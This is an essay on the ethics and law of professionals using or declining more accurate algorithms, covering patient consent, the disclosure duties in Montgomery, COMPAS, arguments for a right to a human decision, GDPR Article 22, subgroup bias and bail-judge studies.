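Someone could argue that discretion is valuable in itself, because using one's own judgment is part of what makes skilled work worth doing. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, distinguish autonomy over a particular area of life from autonomy over one's life as a whole. In one of their examples, a woman largely runs her own life but lacks autonomy at work, because her employer keeps giving her projects she dislikes. A rule that radiologists must consult a program would take away much less autonomy than that, since they could still override it. Few patients would accept a dentist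 who skipped X-rays because he found the work more satisfying without them. The radiologists' loss is likewise real but small compared with the harm of a missed cancer.

A professional's discretion has more weight when patients lose nothing by it. If a rule is no more accurate than her own judgment and the costs are similar, she can reasonably use whichever she prefers. A doctor may also object in conscience to a particular program for reading scans, perhaps because its developer trained it on medical records without permission. She can act on that objection and still protect her patient by passing the scan to a colleague who uses the program.

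### The decision subject's say

In 2020, Ploug and Holm defended a right for patients to insist that a physician make their diagnosis and treatment plan, though not a right to avoid AI equipment altogether. They argued that physicians help patients work out what they want, that AI systems can be opaque and biased, and that patients may have rational worries about what AI in health care will do to society. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) bases the right mainly on these worries about society. They argue that a patient who thinks AI is bad for society may act on that view in hospital, as a citizen, if her concerns are rational and she can defend them with reasons suited to public debate.

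That condition would be awkward in practice, because a hospital might have to assess a patient's politics or religion before granting her request, even though patients can refuse an operation for any reason. It would be simpler to base the right on a patient's control over her own care and limit it when a human-only diagnosis would do her serious harm, cost too much or deprive other patients of care.

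Ploug and Holm recognise that a patient who refuses AI also gives up its benefits. They therefore propose a second right, to receive a diagnosis from AI alone if that is likely to produce a better outcome, even if no physician can explain it. Berz, by contrast, thinks a doctor can have a duty to follow a program's output only if she can understand it in clinical terms. Ploug and Holm would protect patients by telling them what data the system uses, how it may be biased, how well it performs, and how work is divided between it and professionals. Patients would also have a right to a second opinion. This could come from another AI system, but that system would have to be independent, because the original would repeat its mistake given the same data.

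Current law gives patients only a limited right to refuse the use of AI in their care. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* finds no explicit right in European patients' law to avoid automated medical decisions. In the UK, patients who distrust AI can refuse the treatment it recommends, but *Ethical and legal considerations* finds it less clear that they can stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse their samples.

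A patient's stated preference isn't always her own choice. Rubel and colleagues define autonomy as self-government, which requires competence, values that are one's own, and social conditions that allow one to act on them. Coercion and deceit undermine it. So does forming a preference only because better options are out of reach, as when an employee who keeps missing promotion decides that she never wanted to be a manager. If a doctor has misled a patient about a program's record, the patient's request for a human reading isn't autonomous, and the doctor can't use that request as an excuse.

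Defendants have no right to refuse judgment, but they can have a claim about how they are judged. Rubel and colleagues discuss Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges after a shooting in 2013. The judge ordered a report that used COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret. COMPAS considers facts such as a defendant's job, associates and age at first arrest, and it rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. Rubel and colleagues hold that an action is permissible only if it fits principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. A defendant could reasonably object to a principle that lets a secret formula influence his sentence, but he could also object to one that lets a judge guess at his risk when a fair, open and more accurate formula is available. His claim about how he is judged may therefore count against a judge who refuses to use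 such a formula, unless he thinks that respect requires a human decision regardless of its accuracy.

### An informed patient asks for a human-only reading

In the screening example, a patient who chooses the radiologist over the program raises her chance of a missed illness by 1 in 2,000 and lowers her chance of a false alarm by about 1 in 100. She might reasonably prefer that trade-off, but she may also choose the radiologist for reasons her doctor finds silly. Many respondents to a pilot survey, *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, thought patients should be free to reject AI even when this is unwise.

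If a patient refuses to have an algorithm read her scan, her doctor would not be negligent in reading it alone, because she has knowingly accepted the extra risk. The doctor must first make sure that she understands that risk. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which concerns large language models (the systems behind chatbots), advises clinicians to find out exactly what a patient objects to and to explain the consequences, such as a slower review. *The ménage à trois of healthcare* would let patients accept or reject AI at each step of their care. A patient could then allow a program to sort scans by urgency but not to read hers.

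A patient's consent to a human reading doesn't excuse a careless one. One respondent to the survey worried that professionals would use consent to shift responsibility for AI onto their patients, and doctors could misuse a refusal of AI in the same way. A right to refuse is also meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists, as *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* points out. If the hospital has no radiologist free to read the scan, the patient can only choose between the program and no diagnosis.

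### A patient asks for the tool and the doctor declines

Here the patient hasn't accepted the extra risk and has tried to avoid it. English law may still support the doctor, since professionals decide which tests to carry out. Morally, the doctor needs a reason that concerns the patient's care, not just her own preference for working alone. She could fairly refuse to run a scan through an unapproved app the patient found online, or explain that the hospital's program performs poorly for women who have had the same type of surgery as the patient.

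If a patient asks for a program that is approved, installed and more accurate for patients like her, refusing to use it is harder to defend than not using it when she hasn't asked. The doctor can no longer claim not to have known what she wanted. A doctor who still refuses should at least explain why and help her find someone who will use it.

### The doctor never mentions the tool

A patient who doesn't know that the program exists can't consent to doing without it. *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) is the leading English and Scottish authority on what doctors must disclose. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this, because she thought that women who knew would ask for a caesarean. This happened during the birth, and the baby suffered severe disabilities.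 The UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about the material risks of a recommended treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this patient would.

*Montgomery* concerned treatment, so it may not extend to how a doctor reads a scan. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* reports that some American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would disclose, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know. The debate it describes is mostly about whether doctors must tell patients when they use AI, whereas the radiologist's patients would need to hear that she isn't using it.

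Under a reasonable-patient test, whether a doctor must tell a patient about a safer program should depend on how much safer it is. In routine screening, an extra 1 in 2,000 chance of a missed illness may be too small to require a conversation with every patient. But suppose a woman has a lump and a 50% chance of cancer, and the radiologist would miss 15% of such cancers and the program 10%. Having the radiologist read the scan alone then adds a 1 in 40 chance of a missed cancer, which most patients would want to know about. If the doctor doesn't tell her, she can't choose to avoid that added risk, and her agreement to the scan doesn't cover it.

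Doctors can also keep quiet about a tool they do use. Gerdes (2025) warns of "double paternalism", in which a physician follows a recommendation she can't explain and the patient then follows the physician. Telling patients about the tool, whether or not the doctor uses it, would address both kinds of silence.

### The patient is unconscious

Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious man with a suspected stroke, and the hospital has a program that finds blocked arteries on brain scans more reliably than the doctor on duty. He can't accept or refuse treatment, so English law requires the doctor to act in his best interests, regardless of whether she prefers to work alone. She should use the program unless she has reason to think it is unsuitable for him or would cause a dangerous delay.

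His earlier wishes could change this. If he had made it clear, while well and informed, that he wanted no AI in his care, the doctor would have evidence of what he would choose now. A relative's remark that he disliked computers is much weaker evidence, because few people who dislike computers would accept a worse chance of surviving a stroke to avoid one.

He also can't ask for another doctor's view, and there may be no time to get one. Ploug and Holm note that patients can currently seek second opinions only when treatment isn't urgent, but doctors are more likely to rely too heavily on a program when short of time. An independent AI system might give a second opinion fast enough to help, but the hospital would have to set it up before the man arrived.

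### When someone else bears the harm

A patient's consent covers only the risks she bears herself, and her refusal of AI may also affect other patients. AI support cut the reading work by 44% in the MASAI trial, so a woman who insisted on standard reading would take about 1.8 times as much of the radiologists' time as one who accepted AI. A few such requests would make little difference, but thousands could delay other women's diagnoses. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* therefore says that a hospital needn't always maintain a complete parallel service without AI.

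The limit is clearer with an infectious disease. Suppose a man with a cough asks his doctor not to use a program on his chest X-ray that would make her less likely to miss tuberculosis. He may accept the added risk of a missed diagnosis for himself, but he can't accept the risk of infection for his children or coworkers. The doctor can still respect his refusal if she protects them another way, such as testing his sputum and asking him to stay at home until the result arrives. If she can't, his refusal is a much weaker excuse for not using the program.

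A prisoner who asks the parole board to ignore a formula can give up his own interest in an accurate prediction, but not the interest of the people he might attack. Similarly, a passenger who agrees to let a friend drive her can't accept the risk on behalf of the cyclists they pass. Legislators can accept some risks for the public, as they do when they set speed limits, but a driver doesn't have that authority.

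## The case that some judgments should remain human

A patient may turn down an algorithm because she would rather have a person read her scan. Some writers go further and argue that certain people should get a human decision whether or not they ask for one. If they are right, a judge who refuses to let a more accurate program set a sentence may be doing her duty, even though she will make mistakes the program would have avoided.

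Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made an early and forceful case for keeping some judgments human in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions. He was alarmed that users confided in it and that some psychiatrists looked forward to automated therapy. John McCarthy, another computer scientist, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, which Weizenbaum thought was the wrong question. He granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in a legal or psychiatric case, but held that it would do so on a basis no human being should accept.

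Grove and Meehl called it unethical to use the less accurate method when someone's freedom is at stake, but Weizenbaum denied that accuracy settles the matter. His main reason was that a computer has not lived a human life, so its intelligence will always be alien to human concerns. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) similarly argue that the case for replacing people with machines because people decide badly overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about human beings. But neither point yet explains why a defendant should mind being sentenced by a machine if the sentence is right.

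### Due consideration

In *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (2023), the philosophers David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl argue that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they decide about, both in what they believe about them and in how they act on those beliefs. They think that using a system whose workings nobody can follow sometimes violates this duty, and that this weighs heavily against such systems.

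Suppose two parole boards refuse the same prisoner, and both are right that he would have attacked someone. The first board read his file and refused him mainly because he had assaulted a guard the year before. The second had only a score of 8 out of 10 from a program that nobody can inspect. It doesn't know whether the 8 reflects the assault or the prisoner's postcode, so it can't tell whether it refused him for a reason that ought to count. He could fairly complain that the second board never considered his case, even though its prediction was right.

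The duty applies when the decision-maker must weigh someone's claim to fair treatment, as in sentencing, parole, or an insurer's refusal to pay for an operation. It has little bearing on how a driverless car responds to a pedestrian, who just needs it to brake. It also has little bearing on reading a scan, because whether a patch is a tumour doesn't depend on what the patient deserves, and she wants the answer most likely to be right. Consideration matters more when someone later decides which treatment to offer her.

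The duty allows a board to consult an algorithm. Burgess's count of 21 facts about each parolee would clearly be acceptable, because a board could see every fact and leave out any that it thought unfair. Even an opaque score could serve as one piece of evidence, if the board knew how often such scores had been right and still weighed the rest of the file. But the board could not let an opaque score decide a case alone. A transparent rule might be allowed to do so, since whoever wrote it could have done the considering in advance, as legislators do when they set a pension age.

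The usual reply is that people are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has transparency problems. They worry that critics overestimate how transparent people can be, and so hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard. The board that read the file may be wrong about what swayed its decision. Goldberg's clinicians were inconsistent from one patient to the next, and no explanation of a single diagnosis would have revealed this.

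Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, opposes the argument that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that it is therefore a mistake to ask for more transparency from AI. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations. Even if people and machines are equally opaque, it doesn't follow that we should stop asking for more transparency, since we can ask for it from both.

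Human reasons are also useful even when they don't fully explain the decision. If a board cites the assault, the prisoner can challenge that claim, for instance by showing that someone else hit the guard, whereas a bare score gives him nothing to dispute. But Zerilli and colleagues rightly argue that a judge who refuses to consult a program because it is opaque, and then gives no reasons of her own, shows the defendant no more consideration than the program would have.

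Some people think that due consideration also requires evidence about the individual, instead of about other people like him. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses this with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of those odds, and would believe it whatever the screen showed. A friend believes it because she walks past and sees it. If the screen wasn't blue, the owner was merely unlucky, but the friend's mistake would need an explanation, perhaps a problem with her eyesight.

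A court that convicted a man because most people like him are guilty would have convicted him whether or not he had committed the crime, so the threat of conviction would give him no reason to obey the law. This is a good objection to statistical verdicts of guilt. It is much weaker for bail and parole, where the decision depends on future behaviour that nobody can yet observe.

### Bearing the moral weight

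Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing life-altering decisions to AI would degrade people even if the AI always agreed with human experts. She relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are entitled to simply because they are human moral agents. She thinks a man facing life in prison should have his case decided by someone who understands what the decision will mean for his particular life, endorses it as her own, and tells him the decision. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, AI can't do it because it isn't self-conscious and doesn't share the human vulnerability that makes compassion possible.

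Susienka thinks handing over such decisions also harms the people who used to make them. A judge who has to pronounce a sentence must face the question of whether the punishment is decent. She fears that if nobody has to face that question, citizens will stop asking whether their laws are right and stop feeling responsible for them.

Her argument covers high-stakes decisions within relationships that already carry duties, such as those between judges and defendants or doctors and patients. Sentencing and refusals of life-saving treatment clearly qualify, and parole probably does too. She sets driverless cars aside. Her argument also seems to have little bearing on reading scans, since a radiologist may never meet the woman whose scan she reads. The doctor who tells the woman she has cancer bears the weight, and he can do so just as well if a program found the tumour.

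Susienka's view allows judges to consult an algorithm, provided they make the decision their own instead of merely reporting the output. But she doubts that a power to override the algorithm is enough, because officials feel pressure to go along with it. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for systems they only partly control.

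*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes a plan in Nevada to have AI recommend rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation, then sign or revise it. In five minutes, a referee might catch a wrong name or date but could hardly weigh the evidence from a hearing. The state would in practice have handed the decision to the AI, even though the referee was formally only consulting it.

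As Grove and Meehl saw, the problem with appealing to respect is that a less accurate judge harms the people she is supposed to respect. If she jails a harmless man whom a program would have released, her respect does little to make up for it. Susienka doesn't answer this objection, because she assumes an AI that reaches the same conclusions as experts. She identifies something people lose when AI decides, but doesn't say how many errors are worth making to avoid that loss. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that people whom courts have treated with bias may prefer an AI judge.

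Huq doubts that people always lose something when a machine judges them. In a busy court or welfare office, an official may rank someone in minutes, air their failings in front of strangers, and take a dislike to them. A machine could be less humiliating. Huq mentions Woebot, a therapy chatbot that users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. He may well be right about routine benefit claims. But Susienka's argument also counts against hurried officials, since a judge who disposes of a case in two minutes takes on little of the burden of deciding it. If recognition matters as much as she says, courts need to keep human judges and give them more time.

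Susienka weakens her case by claiming that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. The prisoner's choice between two revolvers is a counterexample. But her main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because a judge can accept that a defendant has a 30% chance of reoffending and still treat him as a person when deciding what to do.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

People often defend human judges by saying that they catch errors machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this defence to weaken as machines improve, so they look for one that doesn't depend on results. They argue that in a democracy the people who make decisions should also be subject to such decisions, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts someone of theft lives under the same law and could one day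 be on trial herself. She can therefore think "there but for the grace of God", and her verdict is part of how citizens govern themselves. Nobody can imprison a program, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson conclude that the legal system will be ready for machine judges only when machines can also be defendants.

Their main example is the criminal jury trial, and the argument extends naturally to sentencing and parole. It could also cover an insurance official who refuses to fund a treatment that she might need herself one day. It doesn't fit diagnosis, since nobody thinks a radiologist must be at risk of a disease before she can look for it on a scan, and it doesn't apply to a car's brakes. The argument also allows consultation, because a juror who hears statistical evidence could still be put on trial herself.

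The roles of judge and defendant are often reversible only in theory. A wealthy seventy-year-old judge knows she is very unlikely to be charged with street robbery. And if reversibility is meant to discourage cruel or self-serving judgments, a society might prevent a machine from making them in other ways, such as publishing the machine's rules and letting elected representatives change them.

In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) connect reversibility with mercy. They argue that a humane legal system needs mercy, that judges who could be in the defendant's place find it easier to be merciful, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Huq had already objected that mercy can't support a right to a human decision, because it is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it. He added that criminal courts now show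 little mercy.

Huq's objection is too quick, because a prisoner with no right to a pardon could still complain if the state abolished the office that grants them. But Huq also notes that an official can sometimes show mercy after an algorithm has classified someone. Mercy therefore requires a person with the power to soften the decision, though that person needn't have made the prediction. Mercy also justifies departing from the algorithm's rating only to be more lenient, so a judge could cite it to release a man rated as dangerous but not to detain one rated as safe.

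### Someone to answer for the decision

Traditionally, whoever makes or operates a machine is responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that this no longer works for machines that learn, because their makers and operators can't predict what the machines will do and so can't fairly be blamed for it. Society must then either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm the machines do.

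The argument covers every machine that learns, including cars and programs that read scans, but the gap matters more in some cases than in others. A pedestrian injured by a driverless car needs compensation and needs the fault fixed, and legislators can make the manufacturer do both, whether or not it could have foreseen the crash. A patient whose cancer a program missed is in a similar position. But someone sentenced to ten years in prison is owed a reason from a person who could have decided otherwise and may still be able to correct a mistake.

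Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. Taylor needed not only a company to sue but also someone who would listen to her and had the power to correct the record.

People can still answer for a decision that an algorithm informed, as long as they have enough time and authority to disagree with its output. A judge has to justify relying on a risk score, as a doctor does with a blood test, by knowing how accurate it is and whether its developers tested it on people like the defendant. Berz's demand that medical tools be interpretable serves much the same purpose as requiring that justification. The judge doesn't have to predict the program's behaviour. If the program sets the sentence alone, officials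 can answer for having bought it, but none of them can tell the defendant why he got ten years.

### The law on human decisions

Many governments have accepted some version of this idea. *The right to human decision* (2026) counts the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed human review of important automated decisions, in which a person has the final say.

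The best-known version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in effect since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Huq traces the idea to a 1978 French law, which barred courts from basing judgments of a person's conduct on an automated profile, and to a 1995 European directive that had little practical effect.

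Article 22 has wide exceptions. It allows a fully automated decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The GDPR also doesn't apply to criminal and security investigations. According to guidance that Huq cites, a decision falls outside Article 22 once a human has meaningfully reviewed it, but the regulation doesn't include a standard for judging the quality of the review, so it is unclear whether the Nevada referee's five minutes would be enough.

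In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A lender therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having a clerk sign off on decisions that follow the score. The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most fully automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention, though it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

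Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which doesn't yet apply, will require developers to design high-risk systems, including some for courts and benefit offices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.

American law has no exact equivalent, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court set a similar limit in Eric Loomis's case. The court let judges see a COMPAS score but held that the score can't be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community.

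These rules restrict handing a decision over to a machine, but none requires a professional to ignore one. Under the ruling in *Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge may not let COMPAS decide, but she may read the score and disagree with it. Article 14 likewise concerns the oversight of a system that someone is using. A radiologist who leaves her program switched off could not cite either in her defense.

### Huq's case against a general right

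Susienka cites Huq as an advocate of a right to a human decision, but Huq rejects a general right of this kind. He points out that people already shape every algorithm by choosing its data and aims, so a right to a human decision must mean that a human reviews the case after the program has classified someone. Such a review lets people supply facts the program lacked, as in Taylor's case. It may also help them accept a bad result. Research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler suggests that people are more willing to obey officials they think treated them fairly, though later work has challenged this.

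But a reviewer who corrects some of a program's mistakes may add more of her own. And if people can ask for review only when a program's decision goes against them, the new mistakes will fall unevenly. Huq compares this with the American federal sentencing guidelines, which he describes as a very elementary algorithm. The guidelines had reduced differences between judges' sentences, but in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that judges were no longer bound by them. The differences then rose sharply again, and in some places almost doubled.

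Huq sees some wider benefits in human decisions. They are slow and expensive, which discourages a state from using its powers too freely, and they leave room for the law to change. He thinks other institutions could provide these benefits more reliably than individuals who may or may not exercise a right.

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. The program would have to use sound training data, meet common industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. He would not use machines where the thing to be predicted has no good measure, as may be true of a teacher's contribution. He would also not use them for decisions with an ethical element, which include many of the questions courts settle at trial.

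Huq and Susienka would therefore probably agree that a human should decide a murder trial. They disagree about the many smaller cases in which an official mostly predicts what someone will do, such as bail hearings. Susienka would ask how much the decision could change the person's life, whereas Huq would ask whether a machine can predict the outcome well. Susienka's test favors a human judge at a bail hearing because someone denied bail can lose his job and home, while Huq's favors a machine because the decision depends heavily on a prediction.

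### The price of a human decision

In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city gave in to community pressure and returned to human judgment, which had a far lower success rate. None of the arguments for human decisions could justify this, because they appeal to the consideration or mercy owed to people, and these decisions were about pipes. The change gave no benefit to residents whose defective pipes stayed in the ground.

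A human decision does give defendants the chance to be heard by a person. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers insist most on human involvement when the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works in such fields. This makes some sense, since a person facing prison has a stronger claim to be heard than one facing a parking fine. But errors also do more harm when the stakes are high, so if an algorithm would make fewer of them, relying on a human does more harm in the cases where people most value a human decision.

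To illustrate the possible downside, suppose 10,000 defendants are awaiting trial and the jails have room for 2,000. If released, 1,000 of the 10,000 would commit a serious crime. A wrongful detention here means that a court jails someone who would have done no harm.

| Out of 10,000 defendants | Judge alone | Program alone | Judge who consults the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people detained | 500 | 700 | 650 |
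| Harmless people detained | 1,500 | 1,300 | 1,350 |
| Dangerous people released | 500 | 300 | 350 |

Judges working alone detain 200 more harmless people than the program would, or one for every 50 defendants. They also release 200 more people who go on to commit a serious crime. If each detention lasts 60 days, the 200 people wrongly detained lose 12,000 days in total, an average of 1.2 days per defendant. Plenty of people might give up a day of freedom to have a human being decide their case, but most defendants would get that human decision without losing any time, while 200 people would be losing two months each.

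Most of that harm is avoidable, because all four arguments are compatible with letting the judge see the program's prediction before she decides. In the example, if the judge looks at the prediction, she wrongly detains only 50 more people than the program would. If she refuses to look, she wrongly detains another 150, who gain no extra consideration or respect from her refusal. Real judges may benefit less from seeing a prediction, and studies of bail decisions can help show how much they benefit.

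A defendant can accept the risk to himself. In the example, a harmless man who chooses a judge working alone raises his chance of detention from about 14% to 17%, and he may think that worthwhile. But, like the prisoner before the parole board, he can't accept the risk on behalf of other people. The judge can't accept it for them either, because she won't go to jail if she is wrong.

Legislators do have that authority, and Susienka wants public deliberation to settle which decisions should stay human. That deliberation would be fair only if people knew roughly how many wrongful detentions they were accepting. Most voters will never have a bail hearing, so they could insist on human judges while knowing that other people, many of them poor, would spend the extra days in jail. Under Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own standard, the people who accept the risk of wrongful detention should be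 people who might face it themselves.

If a legislature has openly reserved decisions about whom to jail for judges, a judge who refuses to let a program decide is doing her duty. But she needs a separate reason to refuse to look at the program's prediction, because looking at it might keep a harmless person out of jail.

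## People alone, machines alone and the two together

A judge who looks at a program's prediction helps defendants only if she then decides better than she would have alone. The charge that it is negligent not to look therefore assumes that the machine's measured advantage would hold for this person and this case. Studies that compare people with machines can't test that assumption on their own. Testing it requires comparing three arrangements: a person deciding alone, a person who consults the algorithm before deciding, and the algorithm alone.

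### From the average doctor to one doctor

Berz mentions a system that Microsoft says correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case studies, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. A doctor can't tell from this how she would compare with the system on her own patients, because she may be better than the physicians Microsoft tested and her patients may be very different from the case studies.

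The average is still evidence about her. As Grove and Meehl argued, she has no good reason to think herself an exception without a record of her own results, and a useful record takes a long time to build. Suppose the radiologist in the screening example believes she misses 10% of cancers, like the program, rather than the usual 15%. An auditor follows up 100 cancers among her patients and finds that she missed 10. Her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%, so she may be no better than average. If one person in 100 is ill, she has to read about 10,000 scans to encounter 100 cancers.

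Anyone who accuses her of negligence can't show that she is average either. But this uncertainty is a reason to consult the program, because she doesn't have to follow its output. Looking takes an exceptional radiologist a few seconds, and it may help an average one find cancers she would otherwise miss. This holds only if looking doesn't make her own reading worse, which it sometimes does.

A tool can also lose its advantage on new patients. The sepsis model, for example, did little better than guessing in an independent test. Sánchez adds that hundreds of American hospitals used it, and that across 38,455 hospital stays it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors still had reason to investigate an alert, because it meant about a 12% chance of a deadly condition, but they would have been badly wrong to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.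 Individual doctors had little chance of noticing the problem because they saw the alerts one patient at a time.

### A tool that is better overall and worse for a minority

Even an accurate average for a hospital's own patients can hide poor results for one group. Suppose that 90 of the 100 ill people in the screening example belong to an ethnic majority and 10 to a minority. The radiologist misses 15% of each group. The program misses 8% of the majority but 28% of the minority, perhaps because few minority patients were in its training data. The table gives the average number of people missed, so some figures are fractions.

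| Who reads the scans | Majority missed (of 90) | Minority missed (of 10) | All missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 13.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Program alone | 7.2 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Program for the majority, radiologist for the minority | 7.2 | 1.5 | 8.7 |

A hospital that looked only at the totals would let the program read every scan, and ill people in the minority would be almost twice as likely to be missed as before. If the hospital rejected the program to protect them, it would miss 6.3 more ill people in the majority and 1.3 fewer in the minority. It can avoid both harms by using the program differently for the two groups.

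A careful radiologist can do better still for a minority patient. She reads the scan first, notes her opinion, then looks at the program's output and recalls the patient if either she or the program flags the scan. A clear result from the program should not reassure her if the scan worries her. Since the program can only add recalls, she finds everyone she would have found alone. If she and the program miss people independently, together they will miss about 4% of ill minority patients (28% of 15%), compared with 15% for the radiologist alone.

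The drawback is more false alarms. Suppose that the minority makes up a tenth of the 10,000 people screened and that the program wrongly flags 6% of its healthy members, the same rate as in the whole population. That adds at most 59 recalls, which cost about £12,000 at £200 each. A missed case costs £50,000, so the extra recalls are worthwhile if the program finds at least one in six of the cancers that the radiologist misses in this group.

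All this depends on someone knowing that the program does worse for the minority. The hospital is unlikely to discover this alone. If it screened 10,000 people and the program missed 3 of the 10 ill minority patients, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Even with 100 such patients, which would require screening 100,000 people, the estimate could easily be off by 9 percentage points. Developers or national bodies have to pool results from many hospitals and publish them by group. Until they do, a radiologist can at least ask how many people like her patient were in the program's trials.

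An algorithm can fail because of what it is built to predict, as well as from too little data. Sánchez describes an audit, based on the records of 49,618 people, of a commercial program that selects patients for extra care. The program used past spending on a patient as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program picked too few Black patients. When the auditors simulated a version that predicted illness directly, the share of Black patients among those picked rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital that had compared the original program's predictions with later spending would have found them accurate, so a careful user also has to check that the program predicts the right thing.

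### Judging judges by the people they release

Bail decisions offer a large test of how people use an algorithm in practice. An American bail judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, treat bail as a good test of whether machine learning can improve human decisions, but point out two obstacles. Courts learn how a defendant behaves only if a judge releases him, so nobody knows whether a man the judge jailed would have committed a crime if the algorithm had freed him. Judges may also care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, so a decision that looks like a mistake may serve another aim.

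Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, cite that study as showing that an algorithm can substantially outperform a judge working alone. They study what happens when judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The law there required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, which largely removes the worry that judges were pursuing other aims.

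Because outcomes were missing for jailed defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about all of those defendants. Angelova and colleagues narrowed this range by relying on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random, which gave each judge a similar mix of defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants with low risk scores, and 14% of those released reoffend or miss a court date. Another releases 90%, and 16% of them do. If the trend continues, about 18% would do so if a judge released everyone with a low score. The researchers used such estimates to work out how the algorithm would have done alone. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that no judge looked worse merely for being lenient.

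The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. At the same release rates, their decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done no worse by overriding at random. About 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same split in their summary in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

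This evidence was missing from the argument about broken legs. Most judges who thought they had found an exception were wrong, but a minority knew something useful that the algorithm did not use. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and money troubles, and the worse ones to demographic facts such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release, and the extra jailing did not reduce misconduct.

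A judge can't easily find out whether she is one of the better ones. The two groups had similar experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify individuals. A judge in that court with no other evidence of her skill should therefore have put her chance of being among the better ones at about one in ten.

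The study is a limited guide to other courts. Its estimates extrapolate beyond the observed release rates, although several methods of extrapolation gave similar results. The judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and a judge who questioned defendants properly might learn more information that the algorithm lacks. The researchers also didn't observe the same court without the algorithm, so they can't say how much its recommendations helped.

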